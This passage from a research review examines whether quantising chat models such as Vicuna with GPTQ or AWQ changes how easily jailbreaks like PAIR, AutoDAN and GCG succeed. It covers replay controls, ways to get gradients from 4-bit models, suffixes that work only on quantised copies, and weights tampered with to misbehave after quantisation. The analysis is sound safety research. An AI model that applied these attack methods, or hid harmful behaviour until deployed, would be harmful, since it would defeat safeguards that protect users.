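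Both models received the same questions, so the best test would compare how many prompts stopped working on the quantised model with how many started working. Belkhiter and colleagues give only totals, but these limit what the two counts could be. All 56 AutoDAN prompts had worked on the original, so none could start working, and 18 stopped. For PAIR, between 17 and 20 prompts stopped working and at most three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split as uneven as 20 to 3 would happen about once in 2,000 comparisons, and GCG's split is even more uneven.

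The changes for the manual attacks could easily be chance. Simple queries succeeded three more times on the GPTQ copy than on the original. Even if only three results changed, all three would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. The GPTQ copy therefore shows no sign of being more cautious in general, and success fell sharply only for prompts that an attack had fitted to the original model.

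The attacks lost about as many successes on the AWQ copy as on the GPTQ copy. On the AWQ copy, 37 PAIR prompts, 40 AutoDAN prompts and 24 GCG prompts succeeded, compared with 36, 38 and 27 on the GPTQ copy. GPTQ and AWQ choose their rounding differently, so the similar losses suggest a shared cause, which could be rounding in general or just replaying a prompt.

Belkhiter and colleagues also report that the success rates of transferred attacks fell more at the higher harm levels. Each level had only seven questions, so a single changed answer moves a success rate by 14 percentage points. A larger test is needed to confirm the pattern.

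### The judge's smaller losses

The size of the drop depends on who scores the replies. For the three fitted attacks, the number of successes out of 56 changed as follows:

| Attack | Human annotators | Phrase matching | Judge, full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 53 → 36 | 52 → 34 | 34 → 17 |
| AutoDAN | 56 → 38 | 55 → 33 | 13 → 11 |
| GCG | 52 → 27 | 56 → 30 | 23 → 18 |

For PAIR, all three methods counted 17 or 18 fewer successes on the quantised model. For AutoDAN, the annotators counted 18 fewer and the judge only two fewer. The judge had counted so few AutoDAN successes on the original model that its count could not fall much.

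The drop disappears if partial compliance also counts. On that looser measure, PAIR rose from 98.2% to 100%, AutoDAN from 91.1% to 96.4%, and GCG from 91.1% to 92.8%. But the measure is of little use here, because simple queries also score 96.4% on both models. The judge rated 62.5% of the AWQ copy's replies to transferred GCG prompts as fully compliant, up from 41.1% on the original. That is hard to believe, because only 53.6% of the AWQ copy's replies passed phrase matching. Either the judge labelled some refusals as compliance or the published table contains an error.

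A later comparison on a smaller Vicuna model shows similar disagreement between scorers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the replies both by matching refusal phrases and with a judge model that checked how specific and convincing the answers were. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate was 90% by phrase matching and 34% by the judge. The figures were 96% and 34% for PAIR, and 100% and 64% for AutoDAN. The judge gave PAP a higher success rate than phrase matching did, 100% compared with 92%, as it also did in HarmLevelBench.

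Many successes of the fitted attacks may therefore be shallow, meaning that the reply agrees to help but contains little useful information. GCG searches for prompts that make the model begin its reply by agreeing, whether or not the rest is useful. If GPTQ mostly turned shallow successes into refusals, the human-scored drop would overstate how much harmful information the quantised copy withheld. The evidence for a real drop is strongest for PAIR, because every scorer recorded one.

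### Prompts fitted too closely to one set of weights

One explanation for the drop is that an optimised prompt exploits details of the original weights that quantisation changes. If so, the prompt should also tend to fail on other models, whose weights differ far more.

Yet suffixes can still work after large changes to the model. In the original GCG paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), suffixes written for Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. Those models have entirely different weight matrices, whereas a GPTQ copy computes nearly the same function as its original. It would be strange for suffixes to work on larger models but fail half the time after quantisation, unless the suffixes in HarmLevelBench were unusually weak.

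The drop in PAIR's success rate is also difficult to explain this way. It fell by 30 points, almost as much as AutoDAN's, even though PAIR's prompts are readable English and should be much less sensitive to small changes in the weights than a string of odd tokens. PAP's prompts are also readable, persuasive English, but their success rate fell by only 7 points. Unlike PAP, PAIR kept revising each prompt until it worked on the original model.

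### Prompts that barely worked

Another explanation, based on the decision-margin account, is that the searches stopped at prompts that only narrowly succeeded, and rounding then made some of them fail. PAIR and AutoDAN lost about a third of their successes, which would require a typical margin of about half a standard deviation of the rounding error.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, found direct evidence that GCG searches pass close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. They ran the same weights in two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and BF16, which round slightly differently. For 50% of the requests with Vicuna-7B and 8% with Llama-2-7B, an ordinary GCG search of up to 200 steps produced at least one suffix that jailbroke the FP16 version while the BF16 version refused. Rounding to 4 bits is much coarser, so it should affect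 more of these borderline prompts. But a request counted if the two versions disagreed at any step, and a search that continued past that step could still end with a suffix that worked reliably on both.

Suffixes also vary widely in strength. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to write 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes work on more requests when they push the model's activations further from refusal. Such suffixes should also be more likely to keep working despite the rounding error from quantisation, although neither study tested quantised models.

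Between 25 and 29 of GCG's 52 successes (48% to 56%) became failures, and narrow margins can't easily account for all of that loss. Rounding errors that were equally likely to push towards refusal or compliance could overturn at most about half of the successes, and only if almost all of them lay right on the boundary between the two. So either the errors were biased towards refusal, or something besides rounding also contributed.

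### Prompts chosen because they had worked once

If an attacker tries many prompts and keeps the one that works, its success may have been luck, so it will usually do worse when somebody tries it again, even on the same model.

PAIR makes up to 25 attempts per question. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of success every time the model answered it, at least one attempt would succeed for 93% of questions, which is close to PAIR's result on the original Vicuna. Replaying the successful prompts would then work only 10% of the time, even on the same unchanged model. If successful prompts worked every time, a replay would lose nothing. Real prompts fall between these two cases. Replay failures that would occur even on an unchanged model could explain all of HarmLevelBench's drop if successful prompts worked again about 68% of the time for PAIR and AutoDAN and 52% for GCG, assuming that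 none of the earlier failures succeeded on replay.

Attack prompts that succeed once on a model can fail when rerun on that same model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They ran each injection six times on Qwen3-4B, the model it was written for, and selected injections that worked at least once for a later transfer test. The selected injections written for a single task succeeded in only 61.3% of their runs on Qwen3-4B. Counting each of these as a success after one good run would have given a starting rate of 100% and a drop of about 39 points on replay, even without quantisation.

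Replies to the same request can vary a lot even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B 50 unaltered harmful requests. The judge found no harmful replies when the model answered each request once, but with 100 replies per request at an ordinary sampling setting, it found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured a related effect caused by the judge model that scores attacks. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labelled it harmful ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single judgement across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they made the judge's decisions deterministic, so it came from borderline replies that the judge labelled inconsistently. When they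 kept only prompts that had passed ten checks during the attack itself, success under the strict test rose by 12 to 30 points.

This scoring effect is probably smaller in HarmLevelBench's results, because human annotators scored them without relying on a randomly varying judge. It also seems too small to explain PAIR's 30-point loss, since passing ten checks in a row is much harder than passing one more. Variation in Vicuna's own replies is a more likely explanation.

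Whether luck in sampling could have affected the results depends on how Belkhiter and colleagues generated Vicuna's replies. If they always used the most likely next token, replaying a prompt on the original model should have given the same answer. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for their own set-up by loading two copies at the same precision, which produced identical outputs. Even without luck in sampling, selection would still matter, because 161 of the 168 prompts across PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG had worked on the original. Only the other seven could newly succeed on the quantised model, so almost any disturbance to the weights would lower the total number of successes.

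### The missing control

Replaying each saved prompt several times on the original model, with fresh sampling, would show how much of the drop is unrelated to quantisation. The GCG prompts worked on 52 questions the first time, and on 27 when replayed on the GPTQ model. If they worked on only about 30 when replayed on the original, quantisation would explain little of that drop. If they still worked on about 50, the quantised weights must be responsible for most of it.

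A second control would replay the prompts on copies of the original model with random noise added to the weights. This would separate the effect of GPTQ's particular errors from the effect of any small disturbance. The noise should change each layer's outputs about as much as GPTQ does on chat prompts. Matching the size of the weight changes instead would be misleading, because GPTQ often changes weights more than plain rounding does while changing the outputs less. The control would need several noisy copies, since a single one might happen to favour compliance or refusal.

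If the prompts failed equally often on the GPTQ copy and the noisy copies, that would indicate that the prompts are fragile. If they failed much more often on the GPTQ copy, GPTQ's errors would be pushing the model towards refusal in a way that random errors of the same size do not. Both comparisons should include prompts that had failed on the original, because PAIR and GCG discard many such prompts during their searches and some may work on a quantised copy.

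Repeating a whole attack on an unchanged model can break a different set of requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran three attack searches with different random seeds on the same undefended model, and the sets of requests they broke had an average correlation of only 0.62. If each search broke half of the requests, two searches would disagree on about 19% of them at that correlation. Repeating the grading on identical replies gave a correlation of 0.926, so most of the variation came from the attack. These were new searches rather than replays, so they don't show how often a saved prompt would fail a second time.

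### Newer models and model families

No one appears to have published a repeat of the GPTQ replay test on a newer model. In the closest recent work, *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) looked for a suffix that jailbreaks a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B while the 16-bit original refuses. The copy used plain rounding rather than GPTQ, and they did not look for suffixes that work only on the original.

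Tests between related models give a rough idea of what to expect. Hofer and colleagues replayed their GCG injections on larger members of the Qwen3 family and on models from other companies:

| Target | Written for one task | Written for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
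| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

On Qwen3-32B, the injections for one task kept 40% of their original success rate, while those for many tasks kept 76%. An injection that has to work in many situations relies less on the details of one case, which may also help it work on a different model. Similarly, a suffix optimised on many requests might lose less of its success rate on a GPTQ copy than one optimised on a single request.

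A 4-bit copy should resemble its original much more closely than Qwen3-32B resembles Qwen3-4B. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models in all 380 source-and-target pairs and found that jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models with similar internal representations. It used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so its finding is most relevant to attacks like HarmLevelBench's role-play and PAP prompts, which kept most of their success on the GPTQ copy.

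Researchers have seen uneven transfer in other kinds of network too. *David and Goliath* (2024) tested small networks for low-power devices with inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. On two datasets, inputs designed for the 32-bit networks worked just as well on the 16-bit versions. Transfer to 8-bit versions was less reliable and depended heavily on the combination of attack and network. The paper attributes the weaker transfer to gradients that no longer point in the same direction after quantisation. These results can't predict a transfer rate for language models, but they are a reason not to generalise from three attacks on one Vicuna model.

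Attackers can also prepare for changes to the target model. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which jailbreaks written for a pretrained model will also work on fine-tuned versions of it. The paper's attack then revises the prompts to make transfer more likely. A similar approach might work for quantised copies, but the paper did not test this. An attacker could also prepare several prompts for each request. If three prompts each had GCG's 48% success rate on the GPTQ copy and succeeded independently, at least one would work 86% of the time. Prompts for the same request probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower.

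### Jailbreaks made by altering the weights

Quantisation can also undo a jailbreak that somebody has built into the model itself. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, simulated an attacker who changes a small number of bits in a model's stored weights. The altered model then complies with harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. They made 150 such changes to each 16-bit model, converted it to a lower precision and measured how often it complied with requests from HarmBench:

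| Model | 16-bit, after tampering | Converted to 8-bit floating point | Converted to 8-bit integers | Converted to 4-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.9% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 39.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 86.8% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 62.3% |

The 8-bit conversions barely changed the success rate. Conversion to 4 bits removed much of the effect but did not restore the models' original behaviour. Without tampering, the 4-bit Llama complied with only 16.4% of the requests and the 4-bit Phi with 8.2%.

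Zahran and colleagues used plain rounding with one scale per channel, so GPTQ might give different figures. The comparison with prompts is also loose, because rounding acts directly on the altered weights but leaves a prompt's text untouched. In both cases, though, an attack fitted to the 16-bit model worked less well at 4 bits. Zahran and colleagues also aimed their attack at the 4-bit model itself, a test that HarmLevelBench lacks for GPTQ. After 150 bit changes chosen for the 4-bit Llama, the attack's success rate was 84.9%, the same as for the 16-bit model. The conversion had disrupted the changes chosen for the 16-bit model, but it had not made the 4-bit model any harder to jailbreak with a new set of the same size.

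## Attacks aimed at the quantised model itself

Someone who has downloaded a quantised model can attack it directly instead of reusing prompts written for the original. Belkhiter and colleagues did this with their AWQ copy of Vicuna 13B. PAIR and AutoDAN succeeded nearly as often as on the original, but GCG's success rate regained only about half of what it had lost when the original's prompts were reused on the copy. They did not attack their GPTQ copy directly, so most of the evidence on direct attacks comes from other quantisation methods.

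### Direct attacks on an AWQ copy

Human annotators counted these successes on the 56 HarmLevelBench questions:

| Attack | Original, direct attack | AWQ copy, replayed prompts | AWQ copy, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 53 (94.6%) | 37 (66.1%) | 48 (85.7%) |
| AutoDAN | 56 (100%) | 40 (71.4%) | 52 (92.9%) |
| GCG | 52 (92.9%) | 24 (42.9%) | 37 (66.1%) |

The fair comparison is between attacks run directly on each model, because each search could then keep whatever worked on its target. PAIR succeeded on five fewer questions with the AWQ copy than with the original, and AutoDAN on four fewer. Either difference could be chance. Even if only five PAIR results changed, all five would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. For four AutoDAN results, the figure is about 12%.

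The drop in GCG's successes is too large to be explained by chance. At least 15 successes disappeared and at most four new ones appeared, a split that chance would produce about once in 400 comparisons.

The other two scorers agree about GCG but not about PAIR:

| Attack | Phrase matching, original → AWQ | Judge (full compliance), original → AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 52 → 55 | 34 → 38 |
| AutoDAN | 55 → 53 | 13 → 10 |
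| GCG | 56 → 40 | 23 → 15 |

By these two counts, PAIR did slightly better on the quantised copy than on the original, so there is little sign that AWQ protected Vicuna from an attacker who can query it and revise the prompt.

In the phrase-matching test, all 56 GCG prompts produced replies without a refusal phrase on the original model, but 16 failed to do so on the AWQ copy. GCG's search itself seems to have fallen short on the copy, possibly because suitable suffixes were rarer or just because GCG had more trouble finding them.

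The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who can choose another method. AutoDAN alone still succeeded on 52 of the 56 questions. A model's robustness depends on how well it resists the best available attack, and by the human count the best attack's success rate fell from 100% to 92.9%.

GPTQ might well behave similarly. When Belkhiter and colleagues replayed the original prompts, the number of successful attacks fell by about the same amount on the GPTQ and AWQ copies, and PAIR needs only a model's replies. But the two methods produce different weights, and only a direct attack on the GPTQ copy could confirm this.

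### TAP against GGUF models

In *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran TAP, a branching variant of PAIR, directly on quantised Llama models, using 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o wrote the attack prompts and judged whether they had worked. The quantised models were GGUF files, and the study did not include GPTQ.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
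|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

At 4 bits, the attack became less successful on two models and slightly more successful on the third. Kumar and colleagues interpret the lower success rates at 4 and 8 bits as a possible "sweet spot" where quantisation makes a model more robust.

Fifty requests are too few to establish this. Llama-3.1's 22-point drop corresponds to 11 requests. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 41 points for that drop. For Llama-3, the interval runs from a 31-point drop to a 7-point rise. The average drop across the three models is 10.7 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

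Kumar and colleagues ran each configuration three times, and averaging the runs should narrow these intervals. However, the published rates may not be averages, because all 12 rates in the table are even percentages. A single count out of 50 always gives an even percentage, while an average of three runs usually would not.

The 8-bit results are a better reason for doubt. An 8-bit copy is much closer to the original than a 4-bit copy, and in tests by Dutta and colleagues 8-bit GPTQ changed no more than 1.4% of exam answers. Yet the attack success rate on Llama-3.1 fell by 26 points at 8 bits, more than at 4 bits, and the rate on Llama-2 rose by 12 points. Rounding is unlikely to have caused such large changes in opposite directions. Different software or a different chat format for the GGUF files could explain them, as could variation between attack runs.

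If the GGUF files ran in a different set-up from the originals, the 8-bit copy is the better baseline. Going from 8 to 4 bits raised the success rate by 4 points for Llama-3.1 and 6 points for Llama-3, and lowered it by 10 points for Llama-2, for an average change of zero.

At 2 bits, in contrast, all three models became much easier to jailbreak, with increases of 22 to 42 points over full precision. Sampling error cannot explain all of these increases. The results do not apply to 4-bit GPTQ, because 2-bit formats have only four levels per weight and do far more general damage to a model.

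### Twelve attacks on small GPTQ models

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing GPTQ directly in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* They tried 12 attacks on 59 models with up to 5 billion weights, using 70 harmful questions, and also compared Qwen2.5 models with their 4-bit GPTQ, 8-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies. Quantisation made the models "slightly" more robust, mainly against attacks that use gradients. AWQ reduced the attack success rate the most, by 15.9%.

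The 15.9% reduction is probably relative. The unquantised Qwen2.5 models had average success rates of roughly 40% to 43%, so a relative reduction of that size would be 6 or 7 percentage points, which fits the word "slightly". The reduction for GPTQ was smaller, but Wang, He and colleagues do not give a figure for it in their discussion.

Five of the 12 attacks, including GCG, use gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. It is unclear whether these searches ran on the quantised copies or on the 16-bit originals. If they ran on the originals, the improvement is another case of prompts working less often when reused on a quantised model. If they ran on the copies, it matches HarmLevelBench's result for AWQ, where the success rate fell most for the attack that needed gradients.

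Wang, He and colleagues suggest instead that quantisation compresses a model's activations, which would filter out the noise that jailbreaks exploit. This explanation cannot be right for GPTQ and AWQ in their usual form, because both round only the weights.

A quantised model might also look safer because it has lost some of its ability. In the same survey, some very small models resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they could not follow the prompts. Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, succeeded less than 10% of the time on the MobiLlama models, which often gave irrelevant replies. But 4-bit GPTQ usually reduces accuracy only slightly, with the largest losses in small models, and loss of ability would not explain why the improvement was concentrated in gradient attacks.

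### Why rounding can hinder a gradient search

GCG chooses its token swaps using gradients, which measure how the model's output changes as its input changes. A defence can make this search fail by removing or distorting the gradients, even though every harmful input remains as effective as before.

Suppose a model refuses as long as 1.5 − *x* is positive, where *x* is an activation that the attacker can influence. The attacker sees that raising *x* weakens the refusal and keeps going until *x* passes 1.5. Now suppose the software first rounds *x* to the nearest whole number. At *x* = 0.3 the rounded value is 0, and a small increase in *x* doesn't change it, so the slope is zero. The refusal still fails once *x* passes 1.5, because *x* then rounds to 2. The model is as easy to jailbreak as before, but an attacker who relies on the slope can't tell that raising *x* would help.

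Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem years earlier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several published defences against altered images mainly obscured the gradients, an effect they called "obfuscated gradients". They broke most of these defences, in some cases by replacing the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation. Gupta and Ajanthan later found that heavily quantised image networks also looked more robust than they were, because their gradients shrank almost to nothing. Rescaling the networks' output scores made the attacks work again.

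One warning sign from that work is a gradient attack doing worse than attacks without gradients, because it has more information and should normally do at least as well. On the original Vicuna, the gradient attack GCG had 52 successes and PAIR, which doesn't use gradients, had 53. On the AWQ copy, GCG had 37 and PAIR had 48. The comparison is only suggestive, because GCG and PAIR search for very different kinds of prompt.

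GPTQ leaves the activations unrounded, so it does not create the staircase in the example. The gradient passes back through each layer by multiplication with the transpose of *Ŵ*, as it would with unrounded weights. The obstacle is usually the software, because programs that run 4-bit models quickly often have code for producing an answer but not for computing gradients.

An attacker can get around this with a differentiable stand-in, a second version of the model that gives the same results but allows gradients. Agnihotri and colleagues built one for their 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B by converting the rounded weights back to a 16-bit format. They confirmed that its weights matched those of the real 4-bit model bit for bit, and they ran all the final tests on the real model. The weights in a GPTQ file also represent ordinary numbers, so the same approach should work there.

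GCG may work even with an imperfect gradient, because it tests candidate swaps on the model before it keeps one. If the gradient comes from the 16-bit original, the candidates will be somewhat worse and the search may take longer, but GCG still keeps only swaps that work on the quantised copy.

A convincing direct test of GPTQ would therefore give each attack the same number of attempts on the original and quantised models, check the gradients separately, and include attacks that need no gradients. If only GCG succeeded less often on the GPTQ model, longer searches could show whether working suffixes were absent or just harder to find.

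### A suffix meant to work only on the 4-bit copy

Agnihotri and colleagues used a modified form of GCG to find a single suffix that would jailbreak the 4-bit copy on many requests but not the 16-bit original. The method rewarded suffixes that made the copy begin to comply and penalised those that did the same to the original. The copy used plain rounding with groups of 128 weights, the same group size as most GPTQ models.

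They developed the suffix on 24 requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should decline, and tested it on the other 426. A judge model and a phrase matcher gave these compliance rates on the held-out requests:

| Scorer and suffix | 16-bit original | 4-bit copy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no suffix | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 |
| Judge, with suffix | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 |
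| Phrase matching, no suffix | 38.26% | 46.24% | 7.98 |
| Phrase matching, with suffix | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.45 |

According to the judge, the suffix widened the gap by only 5.4 points, mostly because the original model complied with 14 fewer requests. The 4-bit copy complied with nine more, up from 188 to 197, which is a small change for a test of this size.

The attack looks much stronger under phrase matching than under the judge. With the suffix, 144 more of the 4-bit copy's replies contained no refusal phrase, but the judge counted only nine more as real compliance. The search had rewarded agreeable openings, and the suffix mostly produced those rather than real compliance.

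The suffix, which had come to resemble instructions about the format of the answer, affected the two models differently. In a sample of 64 requests, the 4-bit copy's replies that began with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37, while the original's replies that began with a refusal rose from 14 to 33. Sixteen of the original's replies described the request as unclear or inappropriate.

The suffix also had a much larger effect on the 24 training requests used to find it than on new ones. On the training requests, the gap measured by the judge moved from 4 points in favour of the 4-bit copy to 25 points against it, a change of 29 points, compared with 5.4 on the held-out set. These figures are rough because each training request counts for more than 4 points, but the difference suggests that much of the effect was specific to those requests.

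This experiment shows that a prompt can jailbreak the 4-bit copy of a model while the original still refuses. It does not measure how easily a direct attack could jailbreak the 4-bit copy, because the search excluded any suffix that also worked on the original. A search without that restriction should do at least as well on the 4-bit copy. The experiment also cannot show which version is more vulnerable without a reverse search for suffixes that work only on the original.

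Plain rounding may also exaggerate what GPTQ would do. In a separate test on 300 SORRY-Bench requests, with a different judge and no suffix, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of requests, the plainly rounded copy with 19.00% and an AWQ copy with 11.00%. The differences of about 4 points from the 16-bit model are within sampling error, but the results give no reason to assume that a method using calibration data, such as GPTQ, would increase compliance as plain rounding appeared to.

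### Prompts whose outcome depends on the number format

Rounding differences much smaller than these can decide whether a prompt works. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary GCG searches only occasionally reach the narrow region where two number formats give different outcomes, and built PrecisionDiff to search for it. PrecisionDiff runs the same model in both formats and looks for a suffix that makes one version comply while the other refuses. They tested it on 50 AdvBench requests and identified refusals by matching phrases in the first sentence of each reply.

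With up to 500 steps per request, the search found such a suffix for most requests:

| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |

INT16 and INT8 store whole numbers in 16 and 8 bits, unlike the floating-point BF16 and FP16. The search was easiest for the coarsest format, INT8, which took an average of about 21 steps to separate from INT16, compared with 63 to separate FP16 from BF16. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test any 4-bit format, but GPTQ's larger errors should allow even more prompts that work on only one version.

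A rate of 100% means that, for each request, the search found at least one suffix on which the 8-bit and 16-bit models disagreed in the chosen direction. It does not mean that the 8-bit model complied with every harmful request, or that it was weaker than the 16-bit model. Phrase matching also does not show how many of the compliant replies were useful.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both directions for BF16 and FP16, with a limit of 200 steps:

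| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | FP16 refuses, BF16 complies |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 62% | 52% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 72% | 62% |

In every model, the search found many suffixes that worked only on the FP16 version and many that worked only on the BF16 version. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a change of precision enlarges the set of prompts that jailbreak a model. Finding both kinds of suffix fits a simpler explanation, that the change adds some prompts to this set and removes others. Three of the four models did show more disagreements of the first kind, but for two of them the difference was only five requests.

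For GPTQ, this means that an attacker can probably find prompts that work on the 4-bit copy but fail on the original, which a developer who tests only the original would miss. Prompts that work only on the original should exist too. A search for prompts on which the two versions differ will find them whether GPTQ makes the model easier or harder to jailbreak overall, so a researcher has to attack both versions and compare the success rates to learn the overall effect.

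The same sensitivity makes a stand-in less reliable for an attacker. Even with identical weights, the 4-bit model's software may do the arithmetic slightly differently from the 16-bit stand-in used to compute gradients. A prompt that only just works on the stand-in could fail on the 4-bit model, which is a reason to confirm every result on the model people will use.

### Weights prepared to misbehave after quantisation

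Someone who releases a model can tamper with its weights so that it behaves normally at full precision but harmfully once a user quantises it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for several widely used methods, and *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) did so for nine GGUF formats. Whether the attack works on GPTQ depends on the technique. In *AGENTQ* (2026), it succeeded 87% of the time after AWQ and 0% after GPTQ, because GPTQ's corrections to the weights not yet quantised disrupted the tampering. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) reports a different technique that works consistently on both. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) shows that an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to a model, can carry the hidden behaviour even when the model is trustworthy.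 Tests at full precision missed this behaviour, but comparing the adapter's decisions before and after GPTQ detected it in 99% to 100% of trials, with no false alarms for harmless adapters. All of these attacks involve deliberate tampering, so they are not evidence that GPTQ makes an ordinary model less safe.

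## Measurements inside the model

Researchers have looked inside quantised models for the cause of lost refusals but have not yet found it. The internal signals they associate with refusal mostly remain after rounding to 4 bits, even in GPTQ models that appear to refuse far less. Most of these measurements are correlational, because they compare internal values with behaviour without changing the values to see whether the behaviour changes.

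### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found in each one a single direction in this space that largely controls whether the model refuses a request.

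They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations for each group. If *μ* is the harmful average and *ν* the harmless average at the same layer and token, the refusal direction is

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

They calculated this vector at every layer, for each of the chat-format tokens that follow the instruction, and kept the one that worked best in two tests:

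- **Removal** deletes the part of every activation that lies along the direction, at all layers and tokens: *x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. The models then stopped refusing many harmful requests.
- **Addition** adds the whole vector at one layer: *x*′ = *x* + *r*. The models then refused harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

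These tests are causal, because Arditi and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect on the answers.

### The direction after compression

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the same refusal direction in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They quantised the models with AWQ and with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, but not with GPTQ. The best direction stayed at the same layer and token in all four quantised copies, but the layer, the token or both changed in four of the five pruned copies. Removing or adding the direction still worked after compression.

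Chhabra and Khalili also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. The similarity between the directions in the original and compressed models was 0.99 or higher for the quantised copies and 0.34 to 0.90 for the pruned ones. They conclude that quantised models are safer than pruned ones because quantisation preserves the original direction.

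Their evidence for this conclusion is weak, because they ran attacks only on the pruned copies and the originals. Even among the pruned copies, similarity predicted safety poorly. One copy of Llama-2 had a similarity of only 0.35, yet complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original. Some of the low similarity values may also come from comparing directions at different layers or tokens.

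Similarity scores also depend on the number of prompts, because two samples give slightly different directions even in the same model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, estimates the expected similarity between directions from two halves of a sample as

1 / (1 + 4/*κ*), with *κ* = *nρ*²/*d*

where *n* is the number of prompts of each kind and *d* the number of dimensions. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages is *ρ*, measured in units of the typical spread within each group along one dimension. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 256 prompts of each kind, the formula gives 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer.

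Varshney therefore argues that nobody can interpret the 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili report for Llama-2 without knowing *n*. Chhabra and Khalili's methods section describes 128 training prompts of each kind. If they used all of these, and if *ρ* is similar in Llama-2, the expected value would be about 0.97 to 0.99, so 0.996 would be good evidence that the direction barely moved.

In a separate test, Varshney simulated plain rounding in groups on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction's similarity to the original was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the sample had a similarity of 0.980. The gap between 0.965 and 0.980 was three times the variation between random splits, so rounding probably turned the direction slightly.

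### Kadadekar's four probes

Kadadekar took the only measurements of this kind on GPTQ models. The 17 models were six full-precision originals, their six GPTQ copies and five AWQ copies. Kadadekar asked whether any of four measurements could identify the "hidden danger" copies, which had lost refusals but kept their answer quality:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the first output token (how evenly the model spreads its probability) | No detectable difference between dangerous and other copies (*p* = 0.61) |
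| Similarity to the original refusal direction | Above 0.97 in every quantised copy, dangerous or not |
| Calibration (drift in the model's confidence) | No detectable difference (*p* ≥ 0.79) |
| Quantisation error in safety-associated neurons | 1.39 times the error in other neurons, with no detectable difference between dangerous and other copies (*p* = 0.98) |

With only 11 quantised copies, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect. A correlation across 11 models has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

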